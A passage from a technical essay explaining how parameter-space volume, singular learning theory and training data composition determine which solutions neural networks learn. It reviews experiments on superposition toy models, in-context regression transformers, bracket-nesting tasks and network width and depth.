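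The analogy fits the equilibrium account, not the arrival of the frequent. Bayesian learning gives every parameter setting some weight from the start, like a population in which all the variants are already present. Unlike a larger population, a larger training set does not supply more variants.

The threshold also assumes that a wrong answer only reduces a solution's weight. If training continues until the network makes no errors, one contradicting example eliminates a function completely, so an error is more like a lethal mutation than a slightly harmful one. A function that is wrong on 1% of inputs survives n examples with probability 0.99ⁿ, so about half of all training sets of 69 examples rule it out, however large its volume.

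In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) used this survival probability to predict which functions SGD finds. For networks with seven binary inputs, they grouped the functions by complexity and multiplied the share of random networks in each group by the chance that the group's most accurate functions survive the training data. They then trained the networks from 1,000 starting points. For three target functions and several training set sizes, the prediction matched the main trends in the complexity of the functions that SGD found. With more data, the predicted and observed complexities both concentrated around that of the target. Because the comparison groups functions by complexity, it does not show that SGD finds each function at the predicted rate.

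### Volumes that shrink as data accumulate

Treating the volumes as constant is a simplification, because the effective volume of a solution shrinks as the number of examples, n, grows. A setting keeps a substantial weight only if its average loss is within about 1/n of the minimum. Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory describes how fast the volume shrinks. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz et al., 2026) gives the volume of settings within ε of the minimum as approximately ε^λ, apart from a constant and a logarithmic factor, where λ is the local learning coefficient. With ε = 1/n, the effective volume is proportional to n^(−λ).

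Consider two solutions with a single parameter w, one with a loss of w² and the other with a loss of w⁴. The loss stays within 0.0001 of its minimum up to w = 0.01 in the first case and w = 0.1 in the second, a tenfold difference. If the loss must stay within 0.00000001, the limits are 0.0001 and 0.01, a hundredfold difference. The learning coefficient λ is 1/2 for the first solution and 1/4 for the second. For an ordinary bowl-shaped minimum, λ is half the number of parameters. It is lower if many parameters can change with little effect on the loss, which is usual in neural networks.

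The log-odds in favour of A then become

(λ_B − λ_A) ln n − n(L_A − L_B),

plus smaller terms. If A is the less constrained solution, more data increase its volume advantage, but only logarithmically, so the lower loss of B wins in the end. With a difference of 10 in λ and a loss gap of 0.01, the switch comes at about 9,100 examples. The genotypes in a neutral set, by contrast, all have exactly the same fitness, so their number does not shrink as selection becomes stricter.

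*Math for AI safety* (2026) points out that the theory is exact for Bayesian learning but does not apply directly to SGD. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether trained networks switch between solutions in the same way.

### Switches in trained networks

The clearest test uses a toy model of superposition, a tiny network that compresses six inputs into two hidden units and reconstructs them. The network represents each input as an arrow in a plane, and in its main solutions the arrows form regular polygons. A pentagon solution represents only five of the six inputs, which leaves three parameters free and lowers λ by 3/2.

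In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) calculated a λ of 7 and a loss of 0.069 for the pentagon, and a λ of 8.5 and a loss of 0.048 for the hexagon. From these values, the theory predicts that the Bayesian preference moves from the pentagon to the hexagon at about 600 examples. When they sampled parameters from the Bayesian posterior, the switch came between 600 and 700. This confirms the trade-off between volume and loss quantitatively, though only for Bayesian sampling of a network with 18 parameters.

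With SGD, however, Chen and colleagues never saw a network move from the pentagon to the hexagon, even though they trained on 1,000 examples, more than enough for the hexagon to be the preferred solution. Training did move through a series of polygon solutions with falling loss and rising complexity, as the theory suggests.

A second group of experiments used transformers, the type of network behind language models. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) trained a small transformer to predict the next output in sequences of inputs and outputs. Each sequence followed a hidden linear rule from a fixed list. The network could learn a general method (ridge regression) that works for any rule, or memorise the list, which gives a lower training loss but fails for other rules.

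| Rules on the list | Result of training |
|---|---|
| Very few | The network goes directly to the memorised solution |
| 16 to 128 | It approaches the general method, then moves to the memorised solution |
| 182 or 256 | It ends between the two |
| 362 or more | It stays with the general method |

Carroll and colleagues explain the pattern with the log-odds formula. A longer list makes the memorised solution more complex and reduces its advantage in loss, so the general method should prevail for longer. As expected, their estimates of λ rose with the length of the list, but they unexpectedly levelled off above 32 rules. The formula also implies that the memorised solution should always prevail eventually, yet with long lists the networks never left the general method. Carroll and colleagues could not tell whether this was due to limited capacity, too little training or a real difference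 between SGD and Bayesian learning.

In these results, a solution with a higher loss prevails for a time, which networks with perfect training scores could not show. The evidence that it prevails because of its larger volume is indirect, since nobody counted how often random parameters produce either solution.

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, fitted a similar formula to three such tasks. It predicts that training switches from the general to the memorised solution after

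N* = (complexity gap / (γ × loss gap))^(1/(1 − α))

steps. The complexity gap takes the place of the log volume ratio, γ is a constant, and α describes how much more slowly evidence accumulates in training than in Bayesian learning. If α is 0.5, halving the loss gap quadruples the time to the switch, whereas it only doubles n*. The predicted balance between the two solutions correlated at 0.98 or more with the measured one. However, Wurgaft and colleagues estimated complexity by compressing computer code and data, and fitted three constants to the networks' behaviour. The close fit supports the form of the trade-off but does not measure any volumes.

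Each training step in these tasks brings new sequences, so the amount of data grows with training time. In grokking, however, a network switches solutions while the data stay the same. It first memorises its training examples and fails on new ones for a long time, then suddenly learns the general rule. Both solutions have almost no training loss and n is constant, so a data threshold cannot explain the timing. Cullen and colleagues therefore use λ only to rank the solutions and attribute the timing of the switch to the optimizer. In their experiments, estimates of λ during training tracked the onset of generalisation.

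### Solutions that the data cannot separate

If two solutions give the same predictions on every example of the kind used in training, the loss gap is zero and n* is infinite. More examples of this kind cannot reverse the bias toward the solution with the larger volume, and under singular learning theory they strengthen it. If the solutions differ by 1.5 in λ, increasing the number of examples from 1,000 to a million multiplies the odds in favour of the one with the lower λ by about 32,000. In SGD, the starting point and the path of training also influence which solution the network learns.

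Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, studied such a case by training small transformers to judge whether sequences of brackets were correctly nested. The training data left out sequences with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in an incorrect order, such as "))((". A network could therefore score perfectly in training either by checking the nesting or by counting brackets. Testing it on the left-out sequences shows which rule it learned, because only the counting rule accepts them.

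Wang and Murfet trained 100 networks on each of three datasets. The two modified datasets contained additional sequences that both rules reject:

| Training data | Average accuracy on the left-out sequences | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 31% | Most networks count, some check nesting |
| With added sequences that are almost nested | 0.4% | All 100 networks count |
| With added sequences that have almost equal counts | 50% | More networks check nesting |

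The added examples changed the outcome even though they did not distinguish between the rules. Wang and Murfet chose them by estimating how each example affects λ for networks that follow each rule. The almost nested sequences raised λ for the nesting networks and barely changed it for the counting networks, as intended. The other sequences were meant to raise λ for the counting networks, but they lowered it for both kinds, and more for the nesting networks. The change therefore went in the predicted direction, but for a different reason.

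A comparable change in evolution would be a new environment in which phenotypes A and B remain equally fit but fewer of the genotypes for A survive. This comparison is an inference, but it shows why the composition of the data can still matter when performance in training is equal.

### Informative examples and label noise

Examples on which two solutions disagree are far more effective than typical ones. Suppose A and B disagree on 0.2% of inputs, and A loses 5 nats on each of these. The average loss gap is 0.01 nats, so the threshold for a millionfold volume ratio is again about 1,400 examples. On average, A and B disagree on fewer than three of these, which account for the entire loss gap. An engineer who could select such examples would need only three.

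Incorrect labels weaken this effect. Suppose that B is the correct function, a share r of the labels is wrong at random, and each solution gives its own answer a probability of 1 − r. On an example where they disagree, B gains an average of (1 − 2r) ln((1 − r)/r) nats over A. If they disagree on 0.2% of inputs and A has a million times the volume, the thresholds are as follows:

| Wrong labels | Average gain per informative example | Total examples needed | Informative examples among them |
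|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.5 | 1,500 | 3 |
| 20% | 0.83 | 8,300 | 17 |
| 40% | 0.081 | 85,000 | 170 |

Label noise thus acts like weaker selection, and at 50% noise the labels contain no information about which function is right. These thresholds are averages, and individual training sets vary. For example, when labels are mostly correct, about one in 20 training sets of 1,500 examples contains no informative example.

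If a network has to fit every label, label noise rules out simple functions, because they do not reproduce the errors, and leaves only more complex ones. In their 2023 study of simplicity bias, Mingard and colleagues trained networks on 1,000 images of digits with none, 25% or 50% of the labels corrupted. The networks with the stronger bias towards simple functions did much better when all labels were correct, but their lead shrank as the corruption increased.

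The weight of informative examples also matters in language models. Wang and Murfet varied the weight of certain tokens (pieces of text) when training a three-million-parameter model. The model could predict most of these tokens by copying a pattern from earlier in the text. The circuit that does this copying hardly formed when the tokens had zero weight, and it formed earlier when their weight was doubled or quadrupled. In the log-odds formula, these weights changed the loss gap between models with and without the circuit.

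### What extra parameters do to function frequencies

Adding parameters to a network increases the number of settings that produce each function, but this alone does not favour any function over another. Similarly, if every RNA sequence gained a letter that never affected the fold, each neutral set would become four times larger, but the ratios between their sizes would stay the same. Valle Pérez and colleagues argue that once a network can express all the functions, adding parameters changes the functions' probabilities little. Their formula for the seven-input network supports this, because it includes the number of possible functions but not the number of parameters.

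The formulas that Cullen and colleagues derived for a simple type of network show when extra parameters become redundant. In a network with ten inputs and five outputs, each hidden unit adds 15 parameters, of which 14 can independently change the function. The function has only 275 coefficients, so λ for a typical solution rises by 7 with each unit until it levels off at 137.5, at about 20 units. A network with 100 units has 1,500 parameters but the same λ.

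Random sampling gives similar results for width. Peleg and Hein found that the share of random networks that fit a small training set stayed practically constant as they widened the layers. Their networks were large enough to fit the training data at every width.

Adding parameters to a network that is too small can also make new solutions possible. Wurgaft and colleagues found that wider transformers were more likely to memorise, and that the complexity penalty in their formula fell exponentially with width. A narrow transformer may be unable to store the memorised solution accurately, which could explain why these results seem to contradict the claim that width does not change the frequencies of solutions. The penalty comes from trained networks, so it may also reflect an effect of width on the optimizer.

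Depth can change the frequencies themselves. Peleg and Hein found that with more layers, guess and check became less accurate and took more attempts to fit the training data. They conclude that deeper networks produce more complex functions. The increase in attempts is weak evidence for this, because random networks that give every image the same label also fail to fit two classes. The lower accuracy is stronger evidence, though it comes only from training sets of up to 32 images.

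The effect of depth also depends on the type of unit. Mingard and colleagues weakened the simplicity bias in networks with tanh units, whose output levels off for large inputs, by using larger starting parameters. More layers and larger starting parameters both made these networks less accurate on standard image datasets. The size of the starting parameters barely affected the bias in networks with ReLU units. *Neural Redshift* (2024) similarly found that ReLU networks keep their simplicity bias at any depth and parameter size. It also found that the bias depends on common network components, and it describes architectures that avoid it.

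Weakening the bias toward simple functions can harm generalisation even if the remaining bias is very large. In the tanh networks with the largest starting parameters, Mingard and colleagues estimate that the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function. Yet these networks generalised poorly, because complex functions are so numerous. The number of functions that take K bits to describe grows roughly as 2^K. If the probability of each falls as 2^(−K), every level of complexity has about the same total probability. If it falls only as 2^(−0.9K), functions of 100 bits are together about 1,000 times as probable as the simplest ones.

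### Whether redundancy keeps training from getting stuck

Extra units let a network's weights change along paths that preserve its function, much as a population drifts through its neutral set. Suppose a hidden unit is unused because its outgoing weights are zero. Its incoming weights can then change freely, for example until they match those of a working unit. The outgoing weights can then shift gradually from the working unit to the copy, which frees the original unit to change. Gene duplication gives evolution a similar freedom, because one copy can change while the other keeps working.

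However, SGD may not follow the paths that redundancy creates between solutions. In the toy model of superposition, the pentagon has a flat region where the three parameters for the ignored input can change without affecting the loss. The gradient for these parameters is zero there, so SGD does not change them. This may be one reason why Chen and colleagues never saw SGD move from the pentagon to the hexagon. They suggest that the two solutions may be too far apart, that a barrier of high loss may separate them, or that the switch may be rare.

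Width may also help by giving training more starting material. Suppose that a good solution requires at least one hidden unit to start in a suitable state, and that each unit has a 0.001 probability of doing so. A network with 100 units has a 10% chance of containing such a unit, one with 1,000 units has a 63% chance, and one with 5,000 has a 99% chance. In this simple model, greater width acts like a larger mutation supply.

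This would fit Peleg and Hein's finding that width helps only SGD. They also showed that even their narrowest network could generalise well. Training it on 400 images produced settings that fitted all of them and did well on new images. With the small training sets, SGD did not reach such settings, although they existed. It was less likely to find a good solution in the narrow network than in a wide one.

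To test this explanation, researchers could widen the seven-input network step by step and measure how often random parameters produce a given function and how often SGD finds it at each width. If width acts as supply, SGD should find some functions more often in wider networks even though random parameters produce them equally often at every width. Starting all the hidden units as slightly varied copies of a few random ones should then remove most of the benefit of extra width.
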